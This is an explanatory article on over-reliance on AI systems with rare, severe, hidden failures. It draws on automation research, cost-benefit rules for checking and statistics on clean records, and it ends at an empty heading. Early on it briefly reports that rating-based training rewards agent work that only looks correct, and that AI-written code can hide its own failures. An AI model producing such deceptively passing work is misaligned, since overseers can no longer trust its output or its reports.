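# Over-reliance on AI systems with rare, severe and hard-to-verify failures

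## What is different about AI failures that are rare, severe and hard to see?

Over-reliance on an AI system means depending on it more than its failure rate, the stakes and the available checks justify. The problem is worst with systems that work almost every time. A driver-assistance system can steer correctly for months, and a chatbot can answer thousands of medical questions correctly, before a failure injures or kills someone. Often nothing in the output reveals the failure. Users have to decide how far to depend on such systems, and nearly all their experience comes from occasions when nothing went wrong.

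The concern is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers automated work in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits because they thought human operators unreliable, then left those same operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its vocabulary: misuse (relying on automation too much), disuse (neglecting or rejecting it when it would help) and abuse (automating a job without regard for the people who must work with the result). Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate the first two with real cases. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential benefits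 to the mills.

Those users were trained staff, each working with a machine built for one job, but chatbots have brought the problem to the general public. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that fluent, confident text on almost any subject makes a chatbot's errors harder to notice and its limits harder to guess. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems consider people's tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". The newest version of the problem concerns AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines research tasks whose results people struggle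 to judge. It argues that training on human ratings rewards work that looks correct to the raters, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones that human reviewers miss.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. A person can have one without the other. A doctor may distrust a program but follow it for lack of time, and another may trust it but not use it because it is too much trouble to open. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

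Under-reliance means rejecting, avoiding or redoing the work of a system that would have served the user better. Calibrated reliance rises and falls with how dependable the system is in the case at hand. A person can have roughly the right opinion of a system overall and still treat its strong and weak areas alike, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow a machine's wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds. Correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, but when the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software, and some of the missed errors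 were potentially lethal. Errors of omission are harder to guard against because the user has no alert to check.

### An invented example

Suppose an assistant tells users whether two medicines can be combined, and users cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it wrongly answers "safe" once in 10,000 answers, and one in 100 of these errors kills the person who acts on it, the result is one death per million answers.

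Experimenters usually count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. If a user takes pills whenever an assistant says they are safe, and the assistant is wrong once in 10,000 times, then by this definition the user relies appropriately 9,999 times and over-relies once. The user did the same thing every time, so the one case counts as over-reliance only because the user was unlucky.

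Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual count and propose a standard based on expected results. They take the cases where the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own, and define the reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the AI:

γ = Pr(person follows the AI | the AI and the person disagree)

People over-rely on an AI when their γ is higher than that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff, and under-rely when it is lower. Guo and colleagues split the resulting loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

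This is a clear improvement, but it does not fit the medicines user well. The framework assumes that people form their own judgement before they see the AI's, and most patients have no view on whether two drugs interact. They also can't learn when to rely on the AI, because right and wrong answers look alike to them. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the user would solve better alone. Few patients would do better alone, so under that definition the medicines user rarely over-relies, even when a pharmacist is available to check the answer. Judgements about how much reliance is too much should therefore consider the available checks, along with the failure rate and the stakes.

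### How each property misleads the user

When a machine seldom fails, its operators get little practice in handling failures and little feedback on how well they do it. Bainbridge observed that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn how to run a plant only by using what they know and seeing whether it works. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. Similarly, someone who asks the medicines assistant one question a day for ten years has about a 69% chance of never receiving a wrong "safe" answer, and so of never having a failure to learn from.

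Developers face the same difficulty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 typical questions would miss the medicines error about nine times in ten. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces a bad output, then extrapolate from the largest of those probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, the forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful to developers who can recognise a bad output on sight, but do little for patients who can't.

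Severity makes averages misleading. The medicines assistant is right 99.99% of the time. Compare a second invented assistant that is wrong once in 100 answers, always by warning against a harmless pair, at the price of a phone call to a pharmacist. On accuracy the first assistant looks a hundred times better, and it is the only one of the two that kills people. Scale makes this worse. If each answer carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, the chance of at least one death in a million answers is

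1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The individual user and the company running the service can therefore look at the same failure rate and reasonably worry to very different degrees.

Hidden failure removes the signal that would correct the user. Bainbridge described how an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". AI-written software often hides its failures instead. *AIRA* (2026) describes code that compiles, passes its tests and returns a value, but suppresses errors and keeps running in a degraded state that its output doesn't reveal.

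In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to annotate 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The 79% figure probably overstates how often users fail to notice, because it includes users who spotted a bad answer and simply left. In conversations with more than one user message, the share falls to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also ran 2,000 of the old prompts on newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop in failures is more informative than their continued invisibility, because these were single exchanges in which the user had no second message to complain in.

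Users also cannot rely on checking only the hard questions, because how difficult a question feels is a poor guide to where the errors are. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) points to the "jagged frontier" of AI ability, in which a system may do badly on tasks that people find easy and well on tasks they find hard.

### When only some of the properties are present

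Most AI errors lack at least one of the three properties, and people cope with them fairly well through ordinary habits. Two examples in the table below, the spelling mistake and the miscounted steps, come from *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025).

| Failure | Rare | Severe | Hidden | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling mistake in a word processor | No | No | No | The user sees it, fixes it and learns how often to expect one |
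| Miscounted steps on a fitness tracker | No | No | Yes | The user never finds out and loses almost nothing |
| Crash of a hospital's prescribing program | Yes | Yes | No | Staff stop, switch to paper and call for repairs |
| Wrong drug dose that looks plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | The nurse gives the dose |

The crash and the wrong dose differ only in how easy they are to see. The crash may do serious harm, but it prompts people to fix the problem, and everyone who experiences one understands the system more accurately afterwards. After the wrong dose, the staff may attribute the patient's decline to the illness. If they do, they count the episode as another success and trust the program more.

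Saxena and colleagues built a more systematic way to sort errors, for teams deciding whether an AI product is worth developing. They used 774 cases of AI use and AI harm to make seven three-by-three grids with the risky regions shaded. Three of the grids deal directly with errors.

The first grid plots the severity of an error's consequences against how well the system is expected to perform, and so how often it will err. An unwanted song recommendation is a mild error because the listener can skip it, while a high-speed crash in a self-driving car is severe. Errors that are both severe and common rule a product out, but rare severe ones may be acceptable. The second grid plots how often users expect errors against how much error they or the task can tolerate. People who use AI for creative work expect many mistakes and sometimes welcome them. The third plots how easily someone can detect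 an error against the effort needed to correct it. Legal motions drafted by a chatbot rate poorly on this grid because a lawyer who verifies every citation may lose all the time the tool saved.

The medicines assistant could pass the first grid because its errors, though severe, are very rare. It does worse on the second because the task allows almost no error, and users who have seen only good answers will expect few bad ones. It clearly fails the third because its errors are both severe and hard to detect. Saxena and colleagues hold that such a product needs a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk before anyone builds it. A review that considered only how often and how badly the assistant errs could have approved it without such a plan.

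The grids have no numerical thresholds, so two teams could place the same product in different squares. The researchers' own worked cases show how to use the grids, but not whether a product's position predicts harm. Each grid also covers only two factors, while the danger in the medicines example comes from three combined.

### Misplaced trust and excessive self-protection

Users of such a system can make two opposite mistakes, misplaced trust and excessive self-protection. Misplaced trust is acting on every "safe" verdict without considering the stakes. Self-protection is anything a user does to avoid harm from a failure, such as checking the answer, getting a second opinion or not using the system, and it is excessive when its burden outweighs the harm it prevents. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise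 switch the process to manual. Bainbridge also cites an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work.

People can underestimate a machine's reliability and still follow it when it is wrong. In one of the experiments that Skitka reports, undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid whose directives were 94% reliable. They estimated, on average, that only about 82% were correct. Yet when the aid gave six wrong directives, each contradicted by instruments that the students knew to be accurate, they followed 3.92 of the six on average, and only one student resisted them all. This was a laboratory experiment, and nobody's life was at risk.

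Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, offer a possible explanation. Drawing on psychological research, they treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can have a good deal of both. They argue that to avoid over-reliance, people must be able to identify reasons not to rely on a system, and lowering their trust does not give them that ability. A user of the medicines assistant might phone the pharmacist about every vitamin pill after reading an alarming story about vitamins, then at midnight accept the assistant's answer that a blood thinner and a painkiller are safe together, because the pharmacy is shut. A second opinion might be worth the effort for the midnight question, whereas the calls about vitamins take time and prevent little harm.

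## How much checking is worth its cost?

Whether a second opinion is worth having depends on four quantities:

- p is the failure rate, the share of answers that are wrong.
- d is the detection probability, the chance that the check reveals a failure that is present.
- L is the expected loss from a failure that nobody detects, averaged over the harmless failures and the terrible ones.
- c is the full cost of the check, including the user's time and trouble.

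A user who acts on every answer without checking loses p × L per answer on average. A user who checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which adds p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper policy when

c + p(1 − d)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

This assumes that a failure does no harm once someone finds it, and that the check never condemns a correct answer.

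In the medicines example, p is 1/10,000, and one wrong answer in 100 causes a death. If we count a death as a loss of $10 million and ignore lesser injuries, L is $100,000. The $10 million figure comes from assuming that people would each pay about $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is the risk that each of the assistant's answers carries. It is not the price of any particular person's life. So p × L is $10, and even a perfect check on a typical answer is worth no more than that.

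| Check | Cost | Detection probability | Expected loss prevented | Worth it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rereading the answer | $0.50 | 0.02 | $0.20 | No |
| Asking a pharmacist | $5 | 0.9 | $9 | Yes |
| Adding a doctor's visit after the pharmacist | $150 | rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | a further $0.90 | No |

Rereading doesn't help because a wrong answer looks just like a right one. The doctor's visit makes the patient slightly safer, but it is excessive self-protection. The pharmacist has already caught most of what the doctor could catch, so the patient pays $150 to reduce expected harm by 90 cents.

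The conclusions against two of the checks are more secure than the conclusion in favor of calling the pharmacist. If a death is valued at $5 million, the call prevents only $4.50 of expected loss and is not worth making. The doctor's visit would be worth its cost only if a death were valued at about $1.7 billion or more.

The $10 is also an average over all questions. Suppose one question in ten is about drugs such as blood thinners, and these questions carry nearly all the risk. A call about one of these drugs then prevents almost $90 of loss, while a call about a vitamin prevents almost nothing. A patient who calls only about the dangerous drugs is nearly as safe as one who calls about every question, but spends an average of 50 cents per question instead of $5. To do this, the patient has to know which drugs are dangerous, but doesn't have to be able to spot a wrong answer.

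### Why not checking can be rational

If pharmacists caught only 40% of the assistant's errors, a call would prevent $4 of loss and cost $5. The patient would do better not to call, even though the assistant would be as dangerous as before. More generally, the harder a failure is to verify, the lower d is for any affordable check, and the stronger the case for not checking. Someone who acted on an unchecked answer was therefore not necessarily careless, because they may have had no check worth making.

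Better systems can have the same effect. Suppose the developer halves the assistant's failure rate to one in 20,000. Calling the pharmacist now prevents an average of $4.50 of loss, less than the $5 the call costs, so a patient who follows the rule stops calling. Before the improvement, the pharmacist missed one error in ten, so the patient acted on a wrong answer once in 100,000 questions. Without the call, the patient does so once in 20,000. Over 100 million questions, deaths rise from 10 to 50. The change is still a gain by the patient's own valuation, because the total cost per question falls from $6 (the call plus $1 of remaining risk) to $5, but a regulator who judges it by deaths would consider it harmful.

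### Whether to use the system at all

The checking rule assumes that the patient is using the assistant. Whether they should use it depends on the failure rate and cost of the alternative. A patient who would otherwise guess, and would wrongly judge a pair of drugs safe once in 1,000 times, faces an expected loss of $100 per question. Using the assistant, even without checking, cuts that to $10. But if a drug-interaction database takes $2 worth of effort to search and errs once in a million times, its total expected cost is $2.10 per question, compared with $6 for the assistant and the pharmacist together. A patient who has access to the database but uses the assistant instead is over-relying on the assistant, even if they always phone the pharmacist.

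Research on simpler decision aids suggests that some are worse than nothing. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wickens and Dixon that puts the threshold at about 70–75% reliability, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. In the paper's first experiment, students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. They took longer to reach correct answers when an aid that was right only half the time offered suggestions than when they worked alone, even though they could have ignored the aid.

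Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Rieger and Manzey in which people working with an automated aid under time pressure did worse than the aid would have done alone. Human review can make results worse if people overturn correct answers. This matters a great deal when failures are rare, because almost every answer the reviewer sees is correct. Suppose the pharmacist wrongly warns against one harmless pair in 100, and each false warning costs the patient $400 in untreated pain and extra appointments. That adds $4 to the average cost of a call, which cancels the call's entire net benefit.

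### The economics of self-protection

Economists' general theory of such choices goes back to a 1972 paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker. In this theory, "self-protection" means costly effort that makes a loss less likely, and "self-insurance" means effort that makes the loss smaller if it happens. *Prevention and Precaution*, by Courbage, Peter and colleagues, groups both under prevention.

The blog Healthcare Economist sets out the model. A person with income I spends e on protection. The probability of a loss, written here as q(e), falls as e rises, and L is the size of the loss when it occurs. U(x) is the satisfaction, or utility, that the person gets from having x dollars. The person chooses e to maximise expected utility:

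[1 − q(e)] × U(I − e) + q(e) × U(I − L − e)

At the best level of spending,

−q′(e) × [U(I − e) − U(I − L − e)] = [1 − q(e)] × U′(I − e) + q(e) × U′(I − L − e).

The left side is the benefit of the last dollar spent on protection, which is how much it lowers the probability of the loss multiplied by how much worse off the loss would leave the person. The right side is the satisfaction the person gives up by not spending that dollar on something else. For someone who values every dollar equally, the condition becomes −q′(e) × L = 1. They should keep spending until one more dollar would prevent one dollar of expected loss. The checking rule applies the same idea to protection that comes in fixed amounts, such as a $5 call or a $150 visit.

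Disliking risk doesn't always lead people to choose more protection, because protection can fail. Unlike insurance, which pays out after a loss, a check that fails to prevent the loss makes the worst outcome slightly worse, because the time or money spent on it is lost too.

Self-insurance is especially useful against failures that are hard to verify, because it works even when d is zero. A patient might take a new combination of drugs only when someone else is at home to call an ambulance. If that halved the expected loss from a wrong answer, it would be worth $5 per question without anyone having to detect the error. Making a backup before running AI-written code works the same way.

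Insurance sold by a company can weaken the incentive to check. Ehrlich and Becker showed that the effect depends on the premium. If insurers can observe how careful customers are and charge careful ones less, insurance may even encourage self-protection. If they can't, customers bear less of the loss and get no discount for taking care, so they usually take less care, which economists call moral hazard. A clinic with liability insurance would have little financial reason to verify the assistant's answers if doing so didn't lower its premium.

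### When other people bear the harm

Even without insurance, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who gets hurt. Suppose a clinic uses the medicines assistant for its patients and bears, through lawsuits and lost business, only $20,000 of the $100,000 expected loss from an undetected error. A call to the pharmacist costs the clinic $5 and prevents $9 of expected loss, but only $1.80 of that would fall on the clinic. The clinic is therefore better off not calling, although it over-relies on the assistant when its patients' losses are also counted.

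Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) analysed a related problem, in which losses can spread between insured people, as fire can between neighbouring houses. They concluded that people who cannot coordinate invest too little in self-protection, because some of the benefit goes to their neighbours. They found that deductibles, or insurance that depends on who was at fault, can correct part of the shortfall. The same reasoning suggests making AI users, or the companies that supply them, liable for more of the harm that a check would have prevented.

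People can also check too much when the checking takes someone else's time. Patients who can phone a pharmacist for free have no reason to consider the pharmacist's time, so they will call even about vitamins.

### Can anyone be called complacent?

Accident reports often blame complacency, meaning that an operator monitored an automated system too little. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can make this charge without first specifying how much monitoring would have been best. Suppose an operator has many instruments and can look at only one at a time. If warnings on one dial last ten seconds and the operator checks that dial once a minute, the operator will miss about five in six. Once a minute may still be the best rate given everything else that needs watching, so the misses alone do not show that the operator did anything wrong.

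Moray and Inagaki also had a moral objection. They write that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor system design may be at fault. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes this passage. It also reports that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in a British review of accidents and near misses among railway track workers since 2005, appearing in 75% of them. That figure doesn't show whether the workers were too careless, because the review left out workers who took the same precautions without incident.

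Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey defended the concept of complacency in a 2010 review. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues summarise their position in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019). Parasuraman and Manzey found that definitions of complacency broadly agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. They attributed complacency to the way operators with several tasks tend to shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. They accepted that this shift may be rational when the automation is highly reliable.

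Their account gives researchers something to measure besides missed failures, so they don't have to infer complacency from a miss and then explain the miss by complacency. Eye-tracking studies, for example, have found that operators who miss automation failures look less at the automated display. But this only partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because an operator who looks less than others may still be looking enough. Merritt and colleagues' survey has the same problem. It asked 475 people online how often they would monitor automation in various imagined situations and counted less frequent monitoring as greater complacency, even though some of those who chose to monitor less may have been right to.

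Moray and Inagaki are right that a charge of complacency needs a standard. Under the checking rule, a person is complacent if they skip checks for which p × d × L clearly exceeds c. We can apply this standard without knowing the exact best rate of checking. The call to the pharmacist is worth making whenever the assistant errs more than once in 18,000 answers. If the true error rate is anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in 15,000, a patient who never calls is checking too little. If the range extends to rates well below one in 18,000, the charge has no firm basis.

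### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, whereas many researchers attribute it to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. In their account, people weigh the effort of verifying an answer against what they stand to gain, and often decide to accept the answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. They measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

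Checking the AI's answer takes more effort on larger mazes. Participants who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong answers on mazes of 25 by 25 squares than on mazes of 10 by 10. Other participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted line showing the AI's proposed route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. The line made no detectable difference on the small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve unaided.

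The form of the explanation mattered too. Participants accepted more wrong answers when the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), about as many as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

To vary the benefit of checking, the researchers paid 114 participants either $0.01 or $0.50 for each large maze they got right. Participants over-relied less when the bonus was higher. By the checking rule, with a failure rate of 20%, a perfect check was worth at most 10 cents under the high bonus and a fifth of a cent under the low one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, that is about 30 seconds of work and about half a second. A participant who accepted everything for a one-cent bonus was therefore hardly making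 a mistake, even though the researchers counted this as over-reliance.

In the last study, participants could trade some of their reward for an explanation. They gave up more for the highlighted line on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 credits (roughly two cents) more for the line than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use these results to reinterpret earlier experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance. They suggest that in many of those experiments, following the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so the explanation did not make checking easier. This is plausible, and the maze results are good evidence that over-reliance depends on effort and reward. They are weaker evidence that people balance the two correctly, because a participant could check more for 50 cents than for one cent and still check far too little or too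 much.

People also respond to how difficult they expect a task to be, even if they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which participants used an automated aid more when the task was labelled difficult, whether or not it was. When the tasks labelled difficult also carried higher rewards, participants relied more on their own abilities.

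The maze studies tested a situation very different from the medicines assistant. The AI failed on one maze in five, a mistake cost at most 50 cents, and anyone who traced the highlighted route could see the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that the results will apply directly to high-stakes decisions, where people may weigh losses differently.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest gap is that users seldom know p, d or L. The failure rate is hard to learn from experience when failures are rare and silent. The detection probability may be even harder to learn, because a patient gets the same reassurance whether the pharmacist has approved a safe pair of drugs or a dangerous one.

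A checker's general accuracy is also a poor substitute for d. A pharmacist who answers 99% of questions correctly may catch far fewer than 99% of the assistant's errors if those errors concern obscure drugs that pharmacists also get wrong. A second chatbot trained on much the same text could share many of the first one's mistakes. The relevant measure is how often the checker is right when the assistant is wrong, which few users can measure.

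The expected loss depends on facts about the patient, such as age, kidney function and other medicines, that a layperson may not know are relevant. Estimating it also requires putting a money value on death, and reasonable people disagree about that value.

Economists treat decisions under this kind of ignorance separately. Courbage and colleagues use "precaution" only for action against a possible harm when present information is limited but may improve. Besides showing whether an AI system has failed this time, a check can improve that information by helping to show how often the system fails. The rule does not count this second benefit, so it may be worth checking a new system more often than the rule recommends, at least if failures are common enough for checks to find some.

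A patient who believes the medicines assistant errs once in 1,000 answers should value the pharmacist's call at $90, while one who believes it errs once in 100,000 should value the same call at 90 cents. A hundred correct answers in a row would do little to show which patient is right, because both would expect them.

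## What can a user learn from a long run of successes?

About 3,000 correct answers in a row would nearly settle whether the medicines assistant errs once in 1,000 answers or once in 100,000. It would answer 3,000 questions without a mistake only 5% of the time at the higher error rate, but 97% of the time at the lower. However, few people will ever ask about 3,000 pairs of medicines, and the test works only if they find out about every wrong answer.

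### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of the other uses, the probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. The result, 3/n, is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons for any n above 30. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon still cannot rule out a death rate of 3%.

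For the medicines assistant, which gives a wrong "safe" answer once in 10,000 answers, the formula gives these results:

| Answers in a row with no error | Chance of such a record | Upper bound on the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99% | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |

A run of 1,000 good answers rules out a very unreliable assistant, because one that erred once in 100 answers would almost never produce such a run. But an assistant that erred once in 1,000 answers, ten times as often as the one in this example, would still produce one 37% of the time.

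To show that an assistant errs at most once in 10,000 answers, a user would need about 30,000 answers in a row without an error, which would take 82 years at one question a day. An assistant that errs exactly once in 10,000 answers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. It would need a much lower error rate to have a good chance. An assistant that errs once in 100,000 answers would pass about 74% of the time.

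### When most failures stay hidden

These figures assume that the user learns of every failure. If only a fraction v of failures ever becomes visible, a clean record puts a bound on the rate of visible failures, p × v, and the bound on the failure rate itself is

p ≈ 3/(n × v).

If only one failure in 100 is visible, a user needs 3 million answers with no visible failure to bound the failure rate at one in 10,000. That fraction is realistic in the medicines example, where one wrong answer in 100 kills the patient, who then cannot learn from it, and the other 99 may have no effect that anyone would trace to the assistant.

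The formula also requires the user to know v. Users count a task as a success when nothing seems to go wrong, so a clean record may include hidden failures. A user who doesn't know how many failures stay hidden can't turn that record into a bound. If no failure ever becomes visible, a perfect assistant and a terrible one produce the same record, however long it runs.

### An upper bound is not a best guess

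A cautious user who puts the upper bound into the checking rule can overvalue a check. After 1,000 clean answers the bound is one in 333, which makes a call to the pharmacist look worth $270. At the assistant's true error rate, the call is worth $9. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this practice, arguing that 95% upper bounds can backfire when people use them in decisions and that it is better to be "candid than conservative".

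An honest estimate of an assistant's error rate combines the clean record with whatever else is known. In Bayesian statistics, that other knowledge is represented by a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believed before seeing the data. Statisticians sometimes choose a "noninformative" prior to avoid favouring any answer, but different noninformative priors can give different estimates. After 1,000 answers without an error, one common choice gives an estimated error rate of one in 1,002, and another gives one in 2,002. A user would do better to start from published tests of the assistant, if any exist, and adjust slightly for personal experience.

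According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), if a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50–50. If every possible failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of n more clean uses after n clean uses is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over a half. After 1,000 good answers from the medicines assistant, a user who knew nothing else about it should therefore expect about an even chance of at least one bad answer in the next 1,000.

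Other knowledge about a system can improve these odds considerably. Regulators of commercial aircraft want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which would take around 115,000 years to show by testing alone. Engineers therefore also examine how the system works and why it should be free of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if this makes engineers 95% confident that the system has no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can reasonably expect about 10n more failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody can currently achieve this kind of confidence in systems based on machine learning, because the inner workings of these systems are too opaque.

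Both calculations also assume that the future will be like the past. A patient who has asked about vitamins for a year has learned little about how the assistant handles blood thinners. If the developer replaces the underlying model, even the record on vitamins may no longer apply.

### Test miles for driverless cars

Fatal crashes are easier to notice than chatbot errors, but showing that driverless cars rarely cause them still takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on their work, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate for human drivers.

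Under the rule of three, 275 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that the death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles (3 divided by 275 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock estimated the required distance at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the kind of harm and the comparison. They estimated that the fleets of the time would take tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, and concluded that test-driving alone could not show the cars to be safe before release. A company with thousands of cars on public roads can collect the miles much faster, but an individual owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would need about 23,000 years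 for the simplest case.

### Decisions from experience

People who learn from their own outcomes tend to give rare events even less weight than an ideal statistician, who remembers every outcome and weighs it correctly. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004) distinguishes decisions from description, where people are told the odds, as in a medicine leaflet, from decisions from experience, where they have only their own past encounters to go on, as when they cross a busy street or put off backing up a computer. Hertwig and colleagues found that people who decided from experience chose as if rare events were less likely than they were. People who decide from description tend to do the opposite. This difference is called the description–experience gap.

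Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* traces the finding to a 2003 paper by Barron and Erev and shows how quickly experience can change people's choices. When Kahneman and Tversky offered people a hypothetical choice between losing 5 for certain and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, only 20% took the gamble. In a later experiment, participants chose 25 times between losing 1 for certain and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, and the experimenters paid them according to one randomly selected choice. From the sixth trial on, participants saw after each choice what both options had paid. They chose the gamble 49% of the time before this feedback began and 65% of the time after five trials with it.

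The reversal is less dramatic than it may sound because it started from a near tie. Still, a few harmless outcomes moved participants towards the gamble even though they had read the odds. Five draws from that gamble include no loss 77% of the time.

One explanation is that people rely on small samples of their past experience. A sample of k outcomes is more likely than not to miss an event of probability p whenever

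(1 − p)^k > 0.5.

If an event happens one time in 20, a sample of up to 13 outcomes is more likely than not to contain no such event. People who think back to the last ten times will usually recall nothing bad, and will choose as if nothing bad could happen. For the medicines assistant's errors, the same is true of samples of up to 6,931 answers. Someone who asked a question every day for almost 19 years and remembered every answer would still be slightly more likely than not to remember no failure, so poor memory isn't needed to explain why users neglect failures this rare.

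Even experiencing a failure may not make people cautious for long. Erev describes laboratory experiments in which participants chose repeatedly between a safe option and one with a rare extreme outcome. Their response to a rare outcome was weakest three trials after it occurred and strongest 11 to 16 trials after. Erev suggests that people look for past situations that resemble the present one and choose whatever worked best then. Because losses are rare, people have few past experiences that resemble the moments just after a loss, so they can easily miss the danger. These experiments involved quick choices for small stakes, and the pattern may not apply to someone who has just been hospitalized because of a chatbot's error.

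### Pooling the experience of many users

A company or regulator can estimate a very low failure rate by combining the records of millions of users. But sharing these records with users may not make them more careful. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015) tested this with 89 students, who made 200 choices among buttons in a safe area and a risky area. A button in the safe area nearly always cost 2 pence. One in the risky area usually cost 1 penny, but cost 200 pence once in 200 presses. The screen displayed these odds throughout.

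Some students also received a regular summary of the outcomes of all 130 buttons in each area. They chose the risky area 34% more often than students who received no summary, even though the summaries showed the large loss more often. About half of the summaries would have included at least one loss of 200, which a student pressing one button at a time would see far less often. Students who saw the outcome of one random button per area chose the risky area 39% more often. When the risky area had frequent small losses instead of rare large ones, the extra information made very little difference.

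Yechiam and colleagues think that people respond mainly to how often an option turns out better, and the risky area was better nearly every time. The two areas cost about the same on average, so the students did not lose money by taking more risk. But the result casts doubt on whether publishing an assistant's success count would encourage checking. A statement such as "No reported problems in 99.99% of two million conversations" could be accurate and still lead people to rely on the assistant more than they should.

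### Overestimating a risk and taking it anyway

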